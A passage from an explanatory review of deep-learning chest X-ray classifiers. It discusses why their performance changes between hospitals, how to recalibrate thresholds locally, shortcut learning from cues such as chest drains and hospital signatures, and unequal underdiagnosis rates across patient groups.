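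An older study is also evidence against blaming the labels alone. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNets on the same four datasets and tested them across hospitals, mostly against labels derived from reports. The networks' performance on cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion transferred well.

**Sampling** differed too. Rafferty and Rajan kept only PA views, which made the hospitals' images more alike and should have helped. But they also balanced the data by discarding many images from the common classes before splitting off the test sets, which may have made the internal tests easier than the external ones. Some of the remaining groups were tiny. PadChest had only 48 images with a pneumothorax left, so a 10% test split would contain about five.

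Rafferty and Rajan say that an image could have several labels, yet in three of the four datasets, including Stanford's, the six label counts add up exactly to the total number of images. If each image in those datasets had only one label, a patient with both an effusion and an enlarged heart would have counted as negative for one of them.

**Training** may matter more than either. Chapagai and colleagues trained on about three times as many NIH images as Rafferty and Rajan. They also varied the brightness, contrast, rotation and zoom of the training images, which teaches a network to ignore some of the differences between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan don't mention doing this. Their networks may have learned features specific to one hospital's images, including cues unrelated to disease (discussed in the next section).

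A processing fault is also possible. When the DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR read ChestX-ray14 images, its AUC was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. But its sensitivity was 0.950 and its specificity was 0.327, which together are clearly better than guessing. Both results can be correct if the scores have an unusual distribution, but the mismatch is a reason for caution.

No one has directly tested any of these explanations. Chapagai and colleagues have released their DenseNet's weights, so researchers could narrow the explanations down by running that network on Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford images and labels. A score of about 0.8 would mean the difference came from training, while a score of about 0.5 would mean it came from the images or labels. Until someone runs this test, the better guess is that a well-trained network keeps most of its ranking ability at a new hospital, since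 Cohen and colleagues' results for common findings and X-Raydar's results in Boston also suggest this. Rafferty and Rajan's results are still a good reason not to rely on an internal AUC, even one of 0.92, to predict performance elsewhere.

### How the label explanation began

Cohen and colleagues argued that networks fail at other hospitals mainly because the labels differ, rather than the images. Performance transferred well for over half of the X-ray findings they tested, and they reasoned that a change in the images should not have hurt the other findings more. This reasoning is loose, because a change in contrast could hide a small nodule but leave an enlarged heart obvious.

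Cohen and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. In some cases, networks from different hospitals largely agreed with each other but matched the labels poorly. For "infiltration", a vague word for pale areas in the lung, the ranking even reversed between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. They therefore suggested naming outputs after their training data, as in "NIH pneumonia". This still makes sense for comparing open models, although later work has given more weight to thresholds and image differences.

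### A commercial system at its default threshold

Hospitals often run commercial systems at the manufacturer's default threshold. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR this way at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The system checks for seven findings and reports any that score 0.50 or more.

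The study included 940 adults with both a chest X-ray and a CT scan. For findings that change quickly, such as effusions, the two had to be taken within two days of each other. Radiologists used the CT scan to confirm each finding, then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray. Only visible findings counted, and the system also had to mark their location correctly. The table gives results for five of the seven findings, with the range across the four hospitals in brackets.

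| Finding | Patients with it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 197 | 84% (69–91) | 87% (81–95) | 63% (14–89) |
| Consolidation or opacity | 172 | 77% (43–86) | 82% (73–92) | 49% (7–72) |
| Atelectasis | 143 | 64% (56–68) | 91% (81–100) | 56% (5–100) |
| Nodule or mass | 91 | 77% (58–83) | 89% (83–94) | 43% (13–69) |
| Pneumothorax | 21 | 90% (88–100) | 98% (96–100) | 48% (0–100) |

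Differences in prevalence explain much of the spread in positive predictive value. At the Istanbul hospital, 4% of patients had effusions, compared with 33% at the Bulgarian one. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at their overall values, that difference alone would raise the positive predictive value from 23% to 76%.

By the published counts, the Istanbul hospital had both the lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity for effusion (69% and 81%) and for consolidation (43% and 73%). If a misplaced threshold were the only problem, one of the two should have gone up as the other went down. The network may therefore have been worse in Istanbul at ranking patients with a finding above those without it, which a new threshold would not fix. But these sensitivities come from only 13 patients with effusion and 14 with consolidation. The network detected consolidation in six of the 14, which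 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 18% to 71%. Each hospital's own radiologists also decided which findings were visible, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than those elsewhere.

The system's scores would help settle this, but Basar and colleagues had only its yes-or-no answers, so they could not calculate an AUC or try another threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a CT-based comparison of commercial tools, had the same problem. Anyone who runs an open network such as X-Raydar can see every score.

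The overall figures probably overstate how often an alarm would be correct in routine use, because patients who need a CT scan are more likely to be ill than the average patient who has a chest X-ray.

### Resetting the threshold

Local recalibration changes how a hospital interprets the network's scores without changing its weights. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* outlines a procedure for blood slides that suits X-rays equally well.

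1. Freeze the network and the steps that prepare the images.
2. Collect local patients with trustworthy labels, and divide them into a calibration group and a test group.
3. If the hospital wants meaningful probabilities, correct them using the calibration group.
4. Choose the threshold on the same group, to meet a sensitivity target fixed in advance. For a target of 90%, this is the score that 90% of the patients with the finding exceed.
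5. Measure sensitivity and specificity once, on the test group.

A common way to do the third step is to replace the network's usual formula with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))), where *s* is the raw score. The calibration data determine *a*, which stretches or squeezes the scores, and *b*, which shifts them all by the same amount. If *a* is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

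Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tried a method that needs less labelling at a Munich university hospital, on a system that was not yet on sale. Six radiology doctors labelled 563 X-rays, chosen to include plenty of each finding, and the team used these to estimate the system's sensitivity at every possible threshold. They then ran the system on 15,786 unlabelled routine X-rays to see how many it would flag at each threshold. They lowered the threshold until gaining another percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the share of X-rays flagged by more than one percentage point.

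For effusions in outpatients, this lowered the threshold from 0.145 to 0.009. Sensitivity rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, specificity fell from 98.0% to 69.3%, and the share of outpatients flagged rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. At the estimated prevalence of 23.5%, the positive predictive value would drop from about 88% to 47%. Rudolph and colleagues present these thresholds as the limit of what is reasonable, and a hospital might well choose less extreme ones. Giving a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity also leaves out how harmful a missed finding is.

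For nodules in inpatients, the method raised the threshold, which cut the share of patients flagged from 38.7% to 22.0% while sensitivity stayed at 90.9%. A single hospital may need more than one threshold. The best thresholds for inpatients and outpatients differed, though all these patients attended the same hospital. The best threshold can also depend on equipment. In the mammography study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, it was 16, 30 or 37 for a single algorithm, depending on the make of the machine.

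### How many local cases it takes

The number of patients who have the finding limits how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity. To know a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

patients with the finding. The World Health Organization uses the same margin in its 2021 toolkit for tuberculosis software, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. At the rates Rudolph and colleagues estimated for outpatients, 138 effusions would take about 590 consecutive patients, but 138 pneumothoraces would take about 5,500. These figures cover only one group, and a sound procedure needs separate groups for choosing the threshold and testing it.

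The Munich team had a radiologist check 400 routine cases, 200 of them outpatients. Only about five of those outpatients had a pneumothorax. The system found 80% of these, presumably four of the five, at both the old threshold and the new one. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%, so the check could not show whether the new threshold helped.

X-Raydar detects 37 findings, many of them rare, so few hospitals could reset every threshold this way. They could search their archives for rare cases, as the Munich team did for its 563 images. The selected cases can be used to estimate sensitivity if they are as subtle as those in routine practice. Hospitals would still need ordinary patients to estimate how many alarms to expect.

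Tuberculosis programmes have the most practical experience of setting thresholds, because many of the products they use come without a recommended one. The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that advises these programmes, lists four strategies, from "set and forget" to a full calibration study. It also warns that a score of 30 means different things in different products, or even in two versions of one product. A hospital would therefore have to set its threshold again after a software update.

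*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between those extremes. In a poor district of Manila, radiologists at a mobile clinic had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team set the software's threshold at 25, where the same share would have been referred. After two weeks, referrals had reached 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it again, to 32, partly because testing capacity was limited.

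The share of people screened who had a positive sputum test fell from 4.9% before the last change to 4.2% after it. Some of that drop may be due to missed cases, or the later groups may have had less tuberculosis. These explanations can't be separated using the data, because people who scored below the threshold were tested only if they had symptoms. Matching the referral rate is quick and kept the clinic running, but it does not measure sensitivity.

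The share of patients flagged is still worth monitoring because it needs no labels. In the invented example, if 10% of patients have an effusion, the network flags 23% of patients at the training hospital and 7% at the second. A drop that large should prompt someone to check a sample of unflagged images. WHO recommends continuing to monitor the software after the initial calibration, including the share of images it classifies as abnormal.

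### What a new threshold cannot repair

Changing the threshold does not make a network better at distinguishing patients with a disease from those without it. *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* tested a chest X-ray algorithm on localiser images, the flat pictures that a CT scanner takes to plan a scan. At the old threshold of 0.350, sensitivity was 16.6% and specificity was 98.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.111 raised sensitivity to 61.2% but cut specificity to 71.7%. The AUC stayed at 0.719 because it does not depend on the threshold, and raising it would require changing the network or the images.

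Retraining the network on local images can improve the ranking, but Cohen and colleagues advised against it, arguing that the network might learn only the peculiarities of the local labels, which would raise its score without improving its reading of the image. This is a fair warning for hospitals that plan to take labels from their old reports, but it may be too strict where radiologists have labelled the local images carefully.

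The same warning applies to resetting a threshold. Suppose a hospital's radiologists report large effusions but often leave out small ones. If the hospital takes its labels from those reports and aims for 90% sensitivity, its threshold will catch 90% of the reported effusions. Small effusions usually score lower, so the network will find fewer than 90% of all effusions, and a test against the same reports will not reveal the shortfall.

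## When networks learn the hospital, the scanner or the treatment

A network can score well on a finding without having learned to recognize it. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so a network could identify many of them by detecting the tube. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that accompanies the finding in the training data but is not the finding itself. A hospital's lettering, a scanner's contrast or signs that a mobile machine took the image can also act as shortcuts, and choosing a new threshold does not remove them.

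### Why training rewards shortcuts

The training loss is lowest when a network's score equals the probability of the label given everything in the image, including tubes and markers. Suppose that 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, and that a drain is visible in 80% of those and in 1% of the rest. One patient's lungs have an appearance that is 19 times as common with a pneumothorax as without. Going by the lungs alone, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to even, which is a probability of 50%. If the image also shows a drain, the odds grow by a factor of 0.80 / 0.01, or 80, and the probability becomes 99%. If it shows no drain, the factor is 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, and the probability drops to 17%. (This assumes that the lungs look the same with and without a drain.)

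Both answers are correct at this hospital, and an internal test would confirm them because the test patients have drains as often as the training patients did. Even a network that detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.9.

Most patients arriving at an emergency department have not been treated yet, so the lack of a drain does not make pneumothorax less likely. If pneumothorax were equally common there, the correct probability for the same lungs would be 50%, but the network would still give 17%, too low for the patients who most need a drain.

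### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The first study to test this kind of network across hospitals also showed how a hospital's identity can become a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained DenseNet-121 networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana as an external test. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the labels there also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

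The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of it and 0.733 on the NIH part. The combined figure can exceed both because the AUC is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly 73% of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 just by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. The network's AUC was 0.815 in Indiana, where recognising the hospital doesn't help.

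The hospitals differed in many ways besides the rate of pneumonia, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had a 5% rate of pneumonia overall, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The second column of the table can be calculated from the rates alone, and the last two give the networks' results.

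| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai, NIH | AUC from knowing only the hospital | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals, but it did no better on patients from Indiana. Its Indiana scores even seem to fall as the imbalance in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals grows, but this is less certain because only 39 Indiana patients had pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

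Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right was a strong clue, but not a necessary one. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression, which affect the whole image, could explain this.

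A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Among portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, another network distinguished inpatients from emergency patients without error. Pneumonia was more common in the inpatients (41%) than in the emergency patients (33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

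### Treated and untreated pneumothorax

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example, involving chest drains, in a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found drains in 80%. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 for all pneumothoraces together.

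A developer who reported only the overall AUC would have been measuring the network mainly on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. Performance on untreated cases matters more, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one usually does little further harm.

This is strong evidence that the overall AUC was misleading, but weaker evidence that the network relied on drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, and small ones are harder for any reader to see, but the study did not compare the sizes of the drained and undrained ones. The three AUCs are also slightly inconsistent. If all three were calculated with the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91.

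Still, there are good reasons to suspect that networks use the drain as a cue. A tube stays visible in the shrunken images most networks receive, whereas a small pneumothorax may not, and Zech and colleagues argue that this loss of detail pushes networks towards such cues. They also point out that an external test may not reveal this shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network that detects drains could do well in all of them and still be of little use to an emergency doctor.

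### COVID-19 networks and their mixed sources

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They often took images of patients with the disease from one collection and images of patients without it from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label almost perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, called this way of gathering data a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. They found that recent networks relied on confounding factors, such as text markers and the edges of the image, instead of signs of disease. As a result, the networks looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. Like Zech and colleagues, they warned that a good external result does not prove that a network uses the right evidence.

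Later work traced the problem to particular datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers, called "detectives", that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the images labelled COVID-19 from the rest, its cue is a possible shortcut in that dataset. Tests with these classifiers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

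Better data removes the crudest shortcuts, but detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays remains hard. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues retrained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from 25 UK hospitals, labelled using PCR swab tests (*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, 2024). They tested the networks on other patients from the same national collection, on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds, whose hospitals had supplied no training images, and on 852 X-rays from Granada in Spain.

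| Test set | Lowest and highest AUC | Best design's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| UK collection | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leeds | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| Granada | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

The networks did no worse in Leeds than on the UK collection, which suggests that they had not relied heavily on cues specific to the training hospitals. They could still have relied on cues that NHS hospitals share. For example, the team counted all images from before the pandemic as negative, so signs of older equipment could have helped the networks predict the label.

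The drop in Granada is harder to interpret because both the images and the labels differed from those in the UK. The Spanish images all came from one type of scanner and were already cropped. The Spanish labels required a positive swab within 24 hours of the X-ray, whereas the UK labels accepted one from 14 days before to 28 days after.

Harkness and colleagues also altered the Leeds test set to find out whether the networks confused COVID-19 with other pneumonias. When they removed patients with other pneumonias, the AUC rose for all ten designs, from 0.78 to 0.88 for the best one. When they kept those patients and counted every pneumonia as positive, the best design's AUC fell to 0.75. A general pneumonia detector should have improved on this second set, so the best design had learned something specific to COVID-19, although it still confused other pneumonias with it. Three of the weaker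 designs did improve slightly on the second set, as a general pneumonia detector would.

Both altered sets include only Leeds patients with a recorded diagnosis for other pneumonias, so the mix of patients changed as well as the labels. The comparison is still useful because it exposes an error that masks and new scanners would not. Pale patches in the lung are a real sign of disease, but they can lead a network to identify the wrong disease.

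### A cue the network can read but may not use

Rafferty and Rajan updated the hospital-recognition experiment with today's main public datasets. They trained a DenseNet-161 to classify images as coming from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 or PadChest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network recognised practically all the images from three of the datasets and 90% of those from CheXpert, with an overall F1 of 0.993. They used only PA views, so the network could not have relied on differences between bedside and standing X-rays.

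Rafferty and Rajan warn that disease networks may exploit these signatures, but a network that can detect a cue does not necessarily use it. In their own experiments, each disease network trained on a single dataset, so the signature was the same on every training image and could not help predict any label. Those networks may have used cues that vary within a dataset, such as the scanner or the ward, but the source classifier is not evidence that they did.

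The signature matters when developers pool images from hospitals with different rates of disease. X-Raydar's training images came from six hospitals and shared one set of outputs. If a finding is more common at some of those hospitals, the network could lower its loss by recognising which hospital an image came from, and an internal test on the same six would not reveal this. Ark is less exposed to this problem because it has a separate head for each dataset, and each head's classification loss compares only images from that dataset.

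Zech and colleagues' balanced experiment is the best evidence that networks don't always use the cues they can detect. The images came from the same two hospitals, which remained easy to tell apart, but pneumonia was equally common in both. The network's AUC was then almost the same internally (0.739) and in Indiana (0.732). The Indiana estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.645 to 0.819, so the experiment could have missed a small dependence on the hospital, but probably not one as large as that in the unbalanced sets.

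Using the hospital as a clue is sometimes reasonable. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital, a doctor would also take that into account. It becomes harmful when the network is used somewhere the association no longer holds, or when someone concludes from a high combined AUC that the network reads lungs better than it does.

To show that a network uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue without changing the disease. Zech and colleagues did this in the training data by varying how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Researchers can also alter a test image, for example by digitally erasing a chest drain, and see whether the pneumothorax score falls. Comparing patients labelled as having no pneumothorax gives weaker evidence. If those with a drain score much higher for pneumothorax than those without one, the drain is probably raising the score, though some patients with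 drains may have a small pneumothorax that the label missed.

### Looking for unknown shortcuts

These tests work once someone suspects a particular cue. Finding the cue is harder, because the usual stratified test divides patients by what the hospital has recorded, such as age or the type of machine. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such tests miss unrecorded differences in the image signal.

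Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by clustering images according to the list of numbers the network computes for each one just before its final layer. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of those in a group with many errors showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. A radiologist comparing the two groups would quickly have seen this difference. On X-rays of arms and hands, however, the method barely separated the groups they were looking for. One likely reason is that training encourages a network to discard variation that does not help to predict the label. An unusual scanner can therefore cause errors without its images forming a group of their own. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines several ways of searching these internal features for shortcuts.

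Researchers can also test for shortcuts by covering part of the image. If a network still detects pneumonia well above chance with the lungs blacked out, it must be using information from outside them, though this may include legitimate signs of illness. If covering the border lowers the network's accuracy, it was probably using the border. A network whose accuracy doesn't fall could still be using a shortcut elsewhere in the image, since the hospital could be identified from most regions of Zech and colleagues' images.

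DeGrave and colleagues used generative networks, which produce altered versions of an image, to see which changes affected a COVID-19 network's predictions. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, this showed that many high-scoring systems used shortcuts. The technique can suggest cues nobody had thought of, but the alterations can leave traces of their own, and a network may respond to those.

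Checking images before training takes less work than finding problems afterwards. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large collection and picks out images for people to check. A check like this might have caught Mount Sinai's reversed emergency images before any network was trained on them.

### More hospitals and balanced data

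The most common remedy is to train on images from more hospitals. This works if the new images break the link between the cue and the label, but it can make matters worse if they introduce a new one. Zech and colleagues' results show both effects. Pooling images from two very different hospitals produced a misleading internal AUC, but the pooled network also had the highest AUC in Indiana, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

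Balancing the data stops the network from gaining by recognising the hospital, but doing it by discarding images leaves much less to train on. The balanced set had 20,000 patients, while the two hospitals had supplied about 154,500 images. The network trained on the balanced set scored 0.732 in Indiana, lower than the 0.815 of the network trained on the full, unbalanced data. The intervals overlap here too, but losing so much data may well have hurt performance more than the shortcut did.

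Developers can keep all the images and weight them instead. If *h* is the hospital and *y* the label, they multiply each image's loss by

*w* = P(*y*) × P(*h*) / P(*y*, *h*)

where P(*y*, *h*) is the share of training images with that label from that hospital. After weighting, pneumonia is equally common at every hospital as far as the loss is concerned. With the full Mount Sinai and NIH data, an NIH image with pneumonia would get a weight of about 8.5, and a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia about 0.3. The 1,353 NIH pneumonia images would then carry 73% of the weight of all the positive examples, although they make up only 9% of them. Any labelling errors among those 1,353 images would have a large effect.

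A related method, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group of patients currently has the highest loss. Both methods require the developer to know which group each image belongs to. Records usually show which hospital an image came from, but a person or another program would have to identify the images that contain chest drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records needed to define groups are often incomplete or missing, and proposes a way to find groups without them.

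### Directing the network to the lungs

Cropping off markers at the edge of the image may not be enough to prevent bias. Harkness and colleagues retrained their three best designs on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs. In Leeds, the best design scored 0.77 with cropped images and 0.78 with whole ones. Either it had not depended much on the borders or the cropped images still contained the cues it used. Cutting out the lungs more exactly does not guarantee success either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation* describes an earlier COVID-19 study by Bassi and Attux in which a network isolated the lungs before classification, but the results still showed bias from the source of the images.

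Newer methods leave the image whole and use lung outlines only during training. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed a heat map of the regions that contributed most to each prediction. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish these heat maps from real lung outlines, and they trained the classifier both to predict the right label and to produce heat maps that the discriminator would classify as real outlines. The discriminator is not needed after training, so the method does not slow the finished classifier.

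With DenseNet-121, the share of the heat map outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and F1 rose from 0.898 to 0.926. When the team rotated the test images slightly, the predicted class changed 9.8% of the time, down from 11.8%. They call a network's dependence on the area around the evidence "framing sensitivity".

This is weak evidence that the method removes shortcuts. All the images came from one public COVID-19 collection, which combines several sources, and the team did no external test. To even out the classes, they added rotated, flipped and blurred copies of images before dividing the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same X-ray could end up in both. In the viral pneumonia class, nearly three-quarters of the 5,000 images were copies.

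A follow-up from the same group, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), replaces the discriminator with a simple penalty that applies only when more of the heat map lies outside the lungs than inside. It also blurs the lungs in the image, shuffles pieces of them or halves their brightness, and penalises the network if one of these changes affects the prediction much more than the others. F1 for DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

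The follow-up is less convincing than the first paper. Ordinary training already put about two-thirds of the heat map inside the lungs, according to the first paper's figures, so the new penalty would be zero for a typical image. The same design with ordinary training put about 90% inside, according to the follow-up's own score. The follow-up is also inconsistent about whether a high score is good or bad. Its table of correct and incorrect predictions matches the first paper's exactly for two of the four classes, although the training method was different.

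Keeping the whole heat map inside the lungs would still leave some shortcuts, because chest drains cross the lungs and differences in sharpness and contrast affect the entire image. It would also be unsuitable for many of X-Raydar's 37 findings, including an enlarged heart, a curved spine and dilated bowel, because the evidence for those lies mostly outside the lungs.

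## Unequal performance between groups of patients

A network's average accuracy can hide large differences between women and men, young and old patients, or ethnic groups. Researchers worry most about underdiagnosis, which means classifying an ill patient as healthy. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its ill patients whom the network classifies as healthy when every group has the same threshold. Many networks have a "no finding" output, so researchers often use it to measure this rate. Among patients whose labels record at least one abnormality, they count those the network marked "no finding". If a hospital uses that output to decide which X-rays can wait, the ill patients marked "no finding" will wait longest.

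### How equal AUCs can hide unequal rates

Suppose a network's raw scores for "no finding" are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the network labels a patient healthy if the score is above 0.

| Group | Mean score, healthy and ill | AUC | Ill patients called healthy | Healthy patients called ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.92 | 31% | 7% |

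Lowering every score in group B by 0.5 doesn't change the group's AUC, just as the AUC doesn't change when a new hospital's X-ray machine lowers every score by the same amount. But because both groups have the same threshold, ill patients in group B are about twice as likely to be missed, and healthy patients in group B get fewer false alarms.

A network can learn this shift simply because one group is healthier. If 50% of patients in group A and 73% in group B are healthy, and the image shows which group a patient belongs to, then the scores in the table minimise the training loss. The network's probabilities are correct for both groups. It misses a larger share of ill patients in group B, but its "healthy" predictions are wrong less often there (11% of the time, compared with 16% in group A).

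### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

In the best-known study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a pool of all three (707,626 images). Each network had a single "no finding" threshold for all patients, chosen to maximise F1. They trained each network five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

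In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In CheXpert and the pooled data, where the team could compare only age and sex, women and younger patients again had the highest rates.

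In ChestX-ray14, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. Few patients were over 80, and the NIH Clinical Center admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying. The reversal suggests that the gaps depend on which patients a hospital treats, and are not a fixed result of how women's or young people's chests look on an X-ray.

Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis: the network called fewer of their healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that random errors would have raised both rates, so the network must have been more likely to call patients in these groups healthy, whether or not they were ill. This inference is right, but a network that has learned that a group is healthier would produce the same pattern, as the invented example shows. Their data also match the other half of the example. Among patients the network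 called healthy, women were less often ill than men, and younger patients less often than older ones.

They argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if illness is rarer in one group, because belonging to a healthier group doesn't help a patient who is ill. This is persuasive for triage, where underdiagnosis harms ill patients by making them wait. But a network that makes any mistakes cannot have the same underdiagnosis rate, the same overdiagnosis rate and equally reliable "healthy" results for two groups with different rates of illness. Developers have to decide which of these matters most for the intended use.

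### Whether the image reveals the group

A network can learn that one group is healthier only if the image shows who belongs to it. X-rays unsurprisingly reveal age and sex, but they also reveal race, which radiologists generally believed they did not. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race. Their AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

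The team could not find what the networks use to recognise race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Networks still recognised race after the team had removed the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, and in most cases a ninth of the image was enough. They also recognised it on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. One result suggests that disease plays a part, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group. This training set may also have been smaller, which could account for some of the drop.

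Results differ for heart ultrasound videos. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The study concludes that the networks were predicting characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data and inferring race from them.

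As with hospital signatures, a network's ability to recognise race does not mean that disease networks use race. Gichoya and colleagues say that their work did not establish any new differences in performance. Their experiments do not support their further claim that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes.

### Other explanations for a gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied to the 2021 study in 2022, arguing that possible biases in the datasets complicate this kind of investigation. Differences in the rate of illness are one of at least four such problems.

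Underdiagnosis rates can differ between groups because the groups have different mixes of illnesses. Suppose a network labels as healthy 10% of patients with effusions and 40% of those with nodules, regardless of group. Its underdiagnosis rate is then 16% in a group where 80% of the ill have effusions and 20% have nodules, but 25% in a group where the split is even. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion.

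Groups can also differ in how staff took their X-rays. Frail patients are more likely to have a bedside AP view, which is harder to read. In MIMIC-CXR, race and insurance are recorded only for patients admitted to intensive care, so comparisons by race leave out many less ill patients. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, which compares US veterans' X-rays with MIMIC-CXR, breaks performance down by sex, by age group and by view. These separate breakdowns help to find weak spots, but they cannot show whether a performance gap between age groups comes from differences in view. To find out, researchers would have to compare age groups within a single view.

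The third problem is that the labels may be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balancing the test set accounts for some differences between patients, but it does not correct for differences in label accuracy.

### Balancing the test set

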